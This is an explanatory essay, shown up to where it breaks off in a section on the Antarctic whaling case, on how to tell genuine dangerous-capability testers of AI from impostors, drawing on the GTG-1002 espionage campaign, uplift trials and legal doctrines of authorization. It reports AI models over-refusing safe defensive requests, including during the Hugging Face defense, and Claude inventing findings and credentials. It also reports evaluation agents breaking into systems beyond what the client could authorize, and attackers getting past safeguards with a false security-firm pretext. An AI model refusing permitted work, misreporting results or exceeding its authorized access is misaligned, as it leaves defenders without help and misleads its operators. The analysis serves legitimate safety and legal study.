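# Telling genuine safety testers from impostors in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

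## What dangerous-capability testing is and how a false claim of research is used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. To learn how much a model would help a criminal, testers often have to make the same requests a criminal would. Criminals can therefore claim that their own requests are safety tests. Whoever judges such a claim needs a way to tell genuine testers, whose purpose is to find, measure or reduce a danger, from impostors, who claim that purpose but have another.

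Hackers used this cover story in an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and labeled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude, Anthropic's model. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Tangermann's *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* quotes a slightly different version from Anthropic's blog post, in which the operators told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. Both versions include a false employer and a false purpose, which a model cannot check if it sees only the conversation.

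The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no count, so outsiders can't calculate an exact success rate. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

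Outside specialists mostly criticized the 80 to 90% figure. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security executive Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could, and the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the operation looked like a hybrid, with people directing an AI system that ran the steps. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it frightening that the AI largely ran the sequence itself. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*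 included the more practical complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognize an attack.

The lie got the operators Claude's help for a while, whether Claude did half the work or nearly all of it, so the exact share matters little to the question of false research claims. A bigger problem is that the account of what the operators told Claude comes from Anthropic, Claude's own developer, whose report includes no transcripts. Still, Mitrokotsa, who doubted the degree of autonomy, accepted that the attackers had presented their tasks as legitimate security tests.

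### What the tests measure and who runs them

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming, and human uplift trials.

Automated assessments give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions from PhD-level virologists about laboratory know-how. In cybersecurity, the task can be an entire break-in. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In its 2026 testing, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The doubts of 2025 about whether a model could chain together a long attack are now much less convincing.

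In red-teaming, people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears. Nobody learns whether a person could have done anything with it, or could have managed as well with a search engine. They argue for measuring uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they express it as a ratio:

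U = HAI / H

Here HAI is how well people perform with the AI model, and H is how well they perform with ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a value of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has turned an incapable person into a threat. They also want trials in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer.

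*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial could not rule out that the models doubled the success rate.

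In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models explained part of the failure. In the cloning task, only 29 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials used a correct combination and method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. On computer-based tasks, by contrast, access to language models had already raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

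The people who run such tests have very different relationships with the company that owns the model. Some are its own staff, as when the developer Reflection ran a small uplift trial before releasing its Beam model. Others work for a government institute such as AISI, or for contractors and universities. Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley collaborated on one trial published in March 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how little access many outside evaluators get. Often they can only send queries and read the answers, and AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Independent researchers who have no agreement with the company test the public product, with the same safeguards as every other customer. The company knows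 its contractors by name, but it may know nothing about an independent researcher except what that person has typed.

### Why a tester's request can match an attacker's

A dangerous-capability test can ask a model for the same output a terrorist would want. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a bioweapon, with help from either its own model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. Evaluators scored the plans on 14 features that a plan would need to work in a laboratory, so a model that did well would have helped produce a good plan for making the virus. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

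*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because a realistic study might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. However, performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the dangerous task. A more realistic test gives the tester more information, but it is also harder to distinguish from an actual crime.

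In cybersecurity, legitimate and malicious requests routinely overlap. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) splits 430 tasks built on existing software flaws into three stages: explaining the flaw, demonstrating that it can be triggered, and building an exploit that uses it to do something unauthorized. A defender may need the demonstration to confirm a repair, while an attacker may need it to start building an exploit. Of the seven closed models tested (those available only through a company's service), five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which the same model may polish a scammer's phishing email and draft a reply for someone baiting the scammer.

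A real evaluation can even have the same effects as an attack. Saebo and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading models to help with the defense, the models refused critical parts of the work, and the company switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

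A user cannot reliably settle the matter by stating a purpose. Saebo and colleagues tested this on five models and 50 tasks, adding a sentence or so of context such as a class assignment or a job on a security team. Three models hardly changed. One became less willing to help with safe requests, and another refused fewer of the risky ones, which would help an impostor.

In an earlier experiment, models refused requests more often when users said they had permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a student competition in which every participant was defending a network with permission. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned this permission and 11.6% of those that did not. The two sets of requests might have differed in other ways, so stronger evidence came from rewriting refused requests without the mention, which lowered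 the refusal rate on the same set of tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models had learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. The models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current refusal rates, but the difficulty remains that an impostor can claim permission as easily as a tester can.

### Three kinds of pretext

A pretextual claim is a statement that an act is safety research, made to gain access or escape liability when the real purpose is something else. People in different positions can make such claims, and a check that catches one kind of impostor may miss another.

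The GTG-1002 operators had no research role. They claimed to work for security firms, and a company that checked who employed them might have caught them.

A real researcher with a second purpose is harder to catch, because the employer, the degree and even the testing contract may all be genuine. Companies sometimes lend testers a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual refusals, and Charnock and colleagues raise the hypothetical case of a malicious evaluator who uses one to get help with a cyberattack. Someone could also begin an honest test, find that the exploit works, and then decide to sell it. Under the definition used here, that person becomes an impostor when their purpose changes, whatever their credentials.

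The remaining pretext is the excuse invented after the act. A person breaks into a system, gets caught, and only then describes the break-in as a test. No gatekeeper could have rejected this claim beforehand, because nobody had made it yet. The lack of an earlier plan, notes, or message to the system's owner tends to expose the excuse. That alone does not prove a lie, though, because a careless but sincere tester may also have left no such records.

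### When someone judges the claim, and in what terms

Someone may have to judge a research claim when a person asks for access, and again when a court or prosecutor decides whether to hold that person liable. At the time of the request, nothing has happened yet and there is little evidence to judge by. The decision is often automatic. Filters run by the provider accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded. A mistake either leaves a defender without help or equips an attacker. An impostor who is refused can also try another model, since the three open-weight models in the same study each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests.

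Whoever decides liability can usually examine a history, including what the person did with the output. The stakes are also different, because a wrong decision can punish a sincere tester or free a criminal. Success at the first stage does not guarantee success at this one, since a company can let someone use its model but cannot authorize them to break into a stranger's network.

The second decision depends on some legal terms. An offense is conduct that the law punishes, defined by a list of elements that the prosecution must prove. One element is usually a mental state, meaning what the person intended, knew, or consciously risked. A defense, in the sense that matters most here, is a reason not to convict even though every element is present.

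A claim of research can show that an element of the offense is missing, or it can support a defense. A sincere tester has not committed an offense that requires intent to cause harm. But if the offense requires only that the person knowingly possessed a forbidden thing, a good purpose does not negate any element, and the tester needs a defense. That could be a public-authority defense, which rests on permission from an official with the power to give it, or a research defense, meaning any rule that excuses an otherwise prohibited act because its purpose was research.

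Two burdens then determine what happens to the claim. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the issue to be considered at all. A defendant whose lawyer says it was a test, but offers no testimony or document to support this, will probably fail to meet it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, to a stated standard, or lose on the issue. Depending on the law, the defendant may have to prove that the research was real, or the prosecution may have to prove that it was not.

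There are three main views on what should separate testers from impostors. On the official-authorization view, only permission from an official with the power to grant it can excuse an act that would otherwise be a crime. On the conduct view, judges should infer a person's purpose from the work itself, including its method, its limits and what the person did with the results. On the verification view, companies or governments should establish who a tester is before a model gives any dangerous help.

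## The view that only an official with power to permit the act can excuse it

A burglar and a security tester may pick the same lock, but under this view either is excused only if an official with the power to permit the act did so.

The best argument for the view is that permission can be checked, for example by looking at a dated document or phoning the official who gave it. But a judge has to infer motive from behavior, and an impostor may behave exactly like a tester. Because permission has to come before the act, the view also rules out excuses invented after an arrest. Honest testers know before they start whether they will be excused, and don't have to hope that a jury will believe them. The official can set limits on the test and be held to account for approving it.

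Checking a permission is harder than it sounds, because someone must find out whether it is genuine, whether it covers what the tester did, and whether the official had the power to grant it. For example, if the Chinese state sponsored the GTG-1002 campaign, an official may well have approved it, but no Chinese official could make it lawful to break into a company in another country.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and official mistakes

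*Public Authority Defense*, an archived entry in the US Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, explains the relevant doctrines. In it, the department admits to "considerable confusion" in the law. The doctrines differ in what the official did and what power the official had.

Actual public authority is the most secure defense. It applies when a defendant knowingly committed a criminal act but reasonably relied on permission from an official who had the power to give it. The standard example is an informant who buys drugs on the instructions of a properly authorized agent. A defendant who was wrong about the official's power has made a mistake of law, which generally does not excuse a crime.

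The defense of apparent authority would excuse a defendant for relying on an official who only seemed to have the power to permit the act. It comes from *United States v. Barker* (1976), a case about a burglary that preceded the Watergate break-in. In September 1971 Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez broke into the Beverly Hills office of Lewis Fielding, a psychiatrist, to look for files on his patient Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Howard Hunt, who worked at the White House, had recruited them and told them the job was a matter of national security. Barker had worked under Hunt at the CIA during preparations for the Bay of Pigs invasion.

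A jury convicted them of conspiring to violate Fielding's civil rights, after the trial judge instructed it that a mistaken belief in Hunt's authority was no defense. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the convictions by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Wilkey would have excused defendants who could show both facts that made it reasonable to rely on Hunt and a legal theory under which someone in Hunt's position could have had the power he seemed to have. Judge Merhige compared the case to reliance on an official's interpretation of the law. Judge Leventhal dissented because he thought the defendants had made an ordinary mistake of law.

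Barker's rule protects people whom a superior has misled. It would also help impostors, who would need only a plausible story about someone who looked official. Courts have generally not followed the rule. The US Department of Justice suggests that the decision may have had so little influence because the charge in Barker had an unusual intent requirement.

The federal appeals court that covers Virginia rejected apparent authority as a defense in *United States v. Fulcher* (2001). Michael Fulcher, a prisoner in Virginia, and his co-defendants faced drug and money-laundering charges over dealing inside the prison. They said they had believed they were working with a Drug Enforcement Administration agent. The court held that a defendant must reasonably rely on an official's actual authority to engage him in covert activity, so an honest belief that the agent had this authority was not enough.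 It described this rule as the unanimous view of the other federal appeals courts that had considered the question.

Disputes also arise over what the official agreed to. In *United States v. Sariles* (2011), Sariles had agreed to give a county deputy in Texas information about vehicles carrying marijuana across the border, to avoid local charges. The deputy testified that he had told Sariles not to carry any more loads himself, and that if he did he would be "on his own." Sariles said that he could not get the information without carrying a load, and that he believed the deputy wanted him to. The appeals court held that only an official with actual power to authorize the federal crime could excuse it, and a county deputy did not have that power. A security tester can reason much as Sariles did. When a company asks for a report on a weakness, the tester may decide that only a real break-in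 will prove it, and treat the request as permission to break in.

Entrapment by estoppel applies when an official wrongly tells someone that an act is lawful and the person reasonably relies on the statement. The government may not then punish that person for the act. Public authority differs in that the official permits an act that would otherwise be a crime. The US Department of Justice gives the example of a man with a felony conviction who bought a gun after a federally licensed dealer told him that he fell within an exception to the ban. The appeals court treated licensed dealers as agents of the federal government when giving out such information, so the buyer had a right to rely on the dealer.

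The official usually has to represent the government that prosecutes. Ed Rosenthal grew cannabis for medical users in Oakland, California. The city had deputized him under its medical cannabis ordinance, hoping he would be covered by a federal statute that protects local officers who enforce drug laws. Federal prosecutors charged him anyway, and a jury convicted him.

In *United States v. Rosenthal* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the statute did not protect Rosenthal, because growing cannabis for patients is not enforcing a drug law. The court also rejected his defense of entrapment by estoppel, because city officials could not speak for the federal government. It reversed his conviction only because a juror had consulted a lawyer friend during deliberations, and a second jury convicted him in 2007. After the first trial, the judge had sentenced him to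 one day in prison, taking into account his belief that he was acting lawfully.

Rosenthal's case counts against the claim that permission is easy to check. Nobody doubted that Oakland had deputized him or that he was doing what the city wanted. He lost on a question about the limits of local power that a careful lawyer could have got wrong. An AI tester with a letter from a state agency or a foreign government would run a similar risk in a federal court.

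When an offense requires criminal intent, defendants who were mistaken about their permission can also argue that they lacked that intent because they sincerely believed they were helping the government. In *United States v. Juan* (1985), a defendant wanted to use classified information to prove that he had worked with a government agency before. As the US Department of Justice recounts, the appeals court said that earlier work did not excuse later crimes, but that he could present the evidence because it made his story more plausible. This argument depends on what the defendant believed, a question the official-authorization view is meant to avoid.

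### What a defendant must disclose under Rule 12.3

A defendant in a federal court cannot surprise the prosecution at trial with a claim of secret permission. Congress added *Rule 12.3. Notice of a Public-Authority Defense* to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure in 1988, and it applies to anyone who claims an "actual or believed" exercise of authority for a law enforcement agency or a federal intelligence agency. It works in this order:

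1. The defendant gives the prosecutor written notice and files a copy with the court clerk, by the deadline for pretrial motions or a later date that the judge sets. The copy must be under seal if it names a federal intelligence agency as the source of the authority.
2. The notice identifies the agency, the member of the agency on whose behalf the defendant claims to have acted, and the period in which this happened.
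3. The prosecutor replies in writing within 14 days, and at least 21 days before trial. The reply must admit or deny that the defendant exercised the authority claimed.
4. The prosecutor may ask for the names, addresses and telephone numbers of the witnesses who will support the claim. The defendant has 14 days to provide them, and the prosecutor then has 14 days to name the witnesses against it.
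5. Both sides must promptly disclose any further witnesses they learn about. The judge may exclude testimony from a witness whom a party failed to disclose, but the rule does not limit the defendant's own right to testify.

A defendant who gives notice and later drops the claim is protected, because nobody may use the withdrawn notice as evidence against him.

The rule makes it difficult to keep a false claim vague. A defendant who names an agent and a month gives the prosecutor something to investigate, and the agent can be questioned under oath. The US Department of Justice argues that the notice should go further than the rule's text requires, stating who gave the permission, when and where, and connecting it to particular crimes in the indictment, even if the official gave it only by "a wink and a nod." The department also argues that a defendant cannot rely on the government having known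 about the crime and done nothing. It warns that the defense would be "a haven for the paranoid felon" if silence counted as permission.

Two prosecutions for contempt of Congress show the procedure in use. Peter Navarro, a former adviser in the Trump White House, announced in *Defendant's Notice Pursuant to Fed R. Crim. P. 12.3* (2022) that he would claim both public authority and entrapment by estoppel. Stephen Bannon, another former adviser, gave a similar notice after refusing a subpoena from the committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, and relied on Justice Department opinions and writings. The US Department of Justice replied in *United States' Response to Defendant's Notice Under Federal Rule of Procedure 12.3* that Bannon's notice was deficient and that neither defense was available to him. The trial judge then barred him from presenting either one. Neither case required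 anyone to decide whether the defendant had meant well.

Rule 12.3 is less helpful when the agency has a reason to deny the relationship, as it might after a covert operation went wrong. The prosecutor who must admit or deny the claim works for the same government, and the relevant records may be classified. The rule also covers only law enforcement and federal intelligence agencies. A safety researcher is more likely to have an email from an AI company or a science agency, and the rule has no procedure for checking such an email.

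### The Coalfire arrests

Two genuine testers went to jail in Iowa in September 2019 even though they had written permission and the police had confirmed it. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company the state's court administration had hired to test its defenses, including the physical security of courthouses. Shortly after midnight on September 11, they entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel and set off the alarm.

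When sheriff's deputies arrived, the men showed them a letter of authorization. A deputy phoned a contact listed in the letter, who confirmed the job, and the deputies seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and said that the building belonged to the county and that state court officials had no power to let anyone break into it. The deputies arrested both men, who spent most of a day in jail before being released on bail of $50,000 each.

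Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possession of burglary tools. State court officials made things worse by saying they had not intended the test to include forced entry, although the contract documents mentioned lock-picking and contradicted one another about permitted hours and methods. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

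The case supports part of the argument for official authorization. The deputies used the letter to establish within minutes who the men were and what they were doing there, which talk about motives could not have established. But the letter did not settle whether the client, the state, could authorize entry to a county building, and the prosecution ended without a court ruling on that question.

AI testers face the same difficulty whenever a test reaches beyond the client's own systems. A developer can permit attacks on its own model, but not on the cloud company that runs the model or on a stranger's website that the model visits. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's approval of the evaluation could not substitute for Hugging Face's consent. A tester therefore needs to know who owns every system the test might touch, but may not know this in advance if the agent chooses its own route.

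### Britain's power to name testers of image models

Child sexual abuse imagery is an extreme case for AI testers because the law forbids the output itself. A company that wants to know whether its image model can produce such material has to try to make some. If the model's safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image and may be committing a crime by possessing it.

When British ministers proposed a change in the law in November 2025, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography, or intimate images made without consent. They could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes most companies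 as relying on "indirect and imperfect methods." A company might, for example, check separately whether its model will produce adult pornography and whether it can depict children, then guess from the results whether it would combine them.

AISI describes the legal prohibition more strongly than the memorandum does, calling creation and possession illegal "in all contexts." British law does have narrow defenses, including one for investigating crime, but the defendant has to prove that this was the purpose. A company testing its own product before release could not safely assume that this defense would cover it.

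British law closely follows the official-authorization view. Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, make regulations that provide defenses for people whom the minister has authorized to carry out "technology testing activities." The purpose of these activities must be either to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material or to test whether the technology can be used to create it.

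Section 112 lists the offenses that the regulations may cover. They include making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, sharing intimate images, and possessing a manual on abusing children, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with tools for generating abuse images. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the wider power would also allow tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

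The lists do not include hacking offenses or offenses involving biological weapons, so the power does not cover most of the dangerous-capability evaluations that AI companies run. The minister can amend the lists by regulation, but the UK Government justified allowing amendments as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, and gave no sign of wanting to extend the scheme to other dangers.

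The Act names no testers. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. According to the memorandum, the minister could also authorize officials in the Home Office or another department. AISI expects the government to authorize only "a small number of organisations." A company with a commercial interest in a good result could therefore test its own model if the minister accepted the company as a tester.

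Section 111 leaves most of the rules for these testers to the regulations, which may:

- attach conditions to an authorization, or let the minister decide them case by case;
- provide for the minister to change, suspend or withdraw an authorization;
- create criminal offenses for breaking a condition, punishable only by a fine;
- charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme.

A fine is light compared with the penalties for the offenses themselves. For example, possessing an image generator built for child abuse will carry up to five years in prison once the new offense takes effect, which had not happened by late August 2026. The UK Government explained the fine as a response to a "narrow group of authorised, but non-compliant, testers." The Act does not settle whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defense. If the regulations remove the defense, the tester could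 also be prosecuted for the original offense, and the fine would matter much less.

Purpose still matters after authorization under section 111. If an authorized company's employee uses the test system to make images for himself, the company's permission is genuine, but his acts do not fit the statutory definition because he is not testing whether the technology can create prohibited material. Discovering this requires examining what he did and why. Naming testers in advance greatly reduces the number of people to watch, but it cannot guarantee that they are all honest.

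Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026, and gave the minister the power to create a defense for testers through regulations. The defense will not exist until those regulations are made, and both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026, more than a year after announcing the plan. Until they do, a British developer that generates an illegal image during a test faces much the same legal risk as before.

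Some of that time may have gone into designing the safeguards. AISI said it would work with the Home Office to consult industry, child-safety organizations, police and academics on the conditions, which have to prevent images from leaking and protect the researchers who see them. On November 27, 2025, Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards," according to the official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. Such precautions are sensible for this material, but testers cannot comply with the conditions until they are published.

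### The American position on the same tests

As of early 2026, the United States had no federal scheme comparable to section 111. Federal law prohibits producing and possessing sexual images of real children. It also prohibits images altered to show an identifiable child and computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from real ones. The statutes contain no general exception for research or testing AI models.

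One federal provision helps people who come across such material by accident. A defendant charged with possession has a defense if there were fewer than three images and the defendant promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A systematic test would quickly exceed that number, and its purpose is to produce the images.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to ban wholly synthetic images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Some of a model's outputs might therefore be lawful in the United States but illegal in Britain. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses this difference, which is still an issue for forensic investigators. The ruling offers American testers little reassurance, because they don't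 know what a model will produce until it has done so, and the result might be obscene or resemble an actual child.

A tester would struggle to use the public-authority defense, because it requires a federal official with actual power to authorize the creation of these images, and no public procedure exists for finding one. Federal permission might also fail to protect the tester from a state prosecutor, the reverse of what happened to Rosenthal. Section 111, by contrast, lets one minister make regulations that provide a defense to offenses throughout the United Kingdom, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish governments where the regulations concern matters within their powers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should protect companies that test their models for this material in good faith.

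### Whether officials become a bottleneck

If only an official can excuse a test, the official can prevent it by refusing or by taking too long. Large companies have lawyers who can apply for permission and negotiate conditions, while an independent researcher may have neither the money nor the contacts. An official might hesitate to authorize someone whose findings could embarrass the government or a company it favors. Meanwhile, offenders need no permission and can start using a new model the day it comes out.

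The UK Government's partial reply is to let the minister add a testing organization or revise its conditions by an administrative decision, which the memorandum compares to a contractual or regulatory process. Parliament has to approve the regulations but does not vote on each tester, because the Government expects the group of authorized testers to change over time and wants to approve new ones "promptly" to avoid a gap in testing.

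This would help once the scheme is running, but it does not address the time needed to set it up. Section 111 also sets no deadline for deciding an application and does not mention appeals. The preceding section, on age and consent checks for certain internet services, expressly allows regulations to provide for appeals. Ministers could still include an appeal in the testing regulations, since section 111 gives only examples of what those regulations may contain. Without one, a rejected researcher would probably have to ask a court to review the minister's decision, which is slow and expensive.

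Child-safety campaigners mostly worried instead that companies would not ask for permission. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the new power but said that testing "cannot be optional." In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, likewise objected that the measure was "permission, not obligation." She proposed requiring companies to assess whether their services could create abuse images and to reduce any risk they found within 14 days.

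The Home Office minister answered that this would duplicate the Online Safety Act, the main British law on harmful internet content, and could create legal uncertainty. He also expected the testing defense to reassure companies that wanted to examine their own safeguards. Kidron was unconvinced, and had complained at an earlier stage of the bill that officials always cited legal challenges, operational difficulties and the limited capacity of the police and the regulator (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*). Officials who give those reasons for not supervising risk assessments may also struggle to process testers' applications quickly.

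The bottleneck matters more when more people need to run the test. For child abuse imagery, a short list of authorized testers is defensible because each additional tester creates more illegal material and another place it could leak from, and a few capable organizations could examine the most widely used models. AISI itself warns that such checks cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run on their own computers.

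Cybersecurity is different because testing is part of the ordinary work of many companies, contractors and students. The owner of a network can already give permission to test it, and owners do so every day without involving the government. If each of those tests needed government authorization, most defenders would either wait for it or work without it. The students in the network-defense competition that Campbell and colleagues studied needed only the organizers' permission, which they had.

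## The view that the work itself shows whether it is research: how courts decide

People who claim to have been doing research usually leave things a judge can examine, such as a question, a method, a quantity of dangerous material and perhaps a result. On the conduct view, the judge should ask whether the stated aim explains them.

Anyone can call an act "research" or give it some other respectable label, as Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, did when he arranged to pay data thieves through the company's reward program for friendly hackers. Doing a researcher's work is harder. Someone who wants to estimate how often a thing happens needs a certain number of trials, has little use for ten times as many, and has to record the results. An impostor can imitate all of this, but his operation will still include parts that serve his real purpose and that the research does not explain.

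The view also works for people without official recognition, such as a student who has no permit but can show a judge a sensible experiment. Nor can a company use a permit to excuse work that makes no sense as research. However, judges have to assess the design of experiments, which many of them would say is not their job. Four judges said so in a case about whales, which tested the view more thoroughly than any case about computers has.

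### The Antarctic whaling case

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over JARPA II, a Japanese program that killed whales in the Southern Ocean. The international whaling treaty has banned commercial whaling since the mid-1980s by setting the catch limit at zero. But Article VIII lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research," on whatever conditions it thinks fit, and the ban does not cover whaling under a valid permit. Japan withdrew its objection to the ban in 1986 and started its first research program, JARPA, the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years, and JARPA II replaced it in 2005.

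Japan's whaling program JARPA II would have done well under the official-authorization view. The treaty let each government issue permits to its own whalers, and Japan had issued them for every season. But in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII. The court said that a government could refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the whaling was for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception."

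The court asked whether the program, JARPA II, involved scientific research, and separately whether the killing was for purposes of that research. JARPA II clearly involved research, since scientific staff systematically collected and analyzed data. The court declined to define "scientific research". Australia had proposed four requirements, based mainly on evidence from one of its experts: clear and achievable questions, suitable methods, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court thought these described well-conceived research rather than what the treaty meant by the term, so a project can be mediocre science and still count as research.

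The court decided what the killing was for by asking whether the program's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives." It took those objectives as given, without asking whether they were important or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them.

Australia called the program a "guise" for commercial whaling and cited statements by Japanese officials that might have satisfied a court looking for insincerity. In 1983 an official said that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another." In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the program was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat."

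The International Court of Justice held that the motives of particular officials did not settle whether Japan's whaling was research, because states often pursue several goals at once. Japan could sell the meat, as the treaty allows, but it could not kill extra whales to fund the research, because the research objectives alone had to justify the program's design. The same rule would work for AI testers, who also have mixed motives. A company may test its model partly for publicity, and a student may want a degree, but neither motive would matter unless it made the test more dangerous than the research requires.

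### How the whaling program failed the test

The court accepted that nobody can examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it, so killing some whales was not unreasonable in itself. It also rejected Australia's argument that the treaty allows lethal methods only when nothing else will work. But it expected Japan to have considered whether tissue samples, satellite tags and sightings could reduce the number of deaths. When a judge asked for that analysis, Japan pointed to a single page from 1997 summarizing a disagreement among scientists, and to a 2007 paper about the earlier program. The paper recommended lethal methods partly because they "could recover the cost for research."

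Japan also planned to kill more whales under JARPA II. JARPA's limit in its last seasons was 440 minke whales a year, while the new program's target was about 850, give or take 10%, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan explained that it now wanted to monitor the whole Antarctic ecosystem and model how whale species compete for food, but the court found that the two programs had much the same subjects and methods. Researchers would normally want to know an experiment's results before doubling its size, but the court noted that Japan had started JARPA II in November 2005, about a year before the treaty's Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA.

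Japan's calculations showed how much a sample size depends on the researcher's choices. If 90% of mature female minke whales were pregnant at the start, detecting a 1.5% drop in that share would take 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. Over six years, detecting a 1% drop would take 1,617 whales a year, and a 2% drop 348. Any of these choices might be defensible, but the research plan rarely explained why Japan chose one value over another, and the chosen values kept leading to a total of about 850 whales. The court thought this supported Australia's theory that Japan had picked the total first and worked backward.

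Japan used the twelve-year period, which gave lower numbers, for fin whales and humpbacks. Even so, under its plan, detecting the chosen change in the age of sexual maturity required at least 131 whales of each species a year, but Japan proposed to kill only 50. The program therefore took more minke whales than it could justify and too few of the other two species to learn what it wanted. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived," partly because the ships could take only the smaller fin whales, so the sample could not be random.

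The court then compared the plan with what the whalers did:

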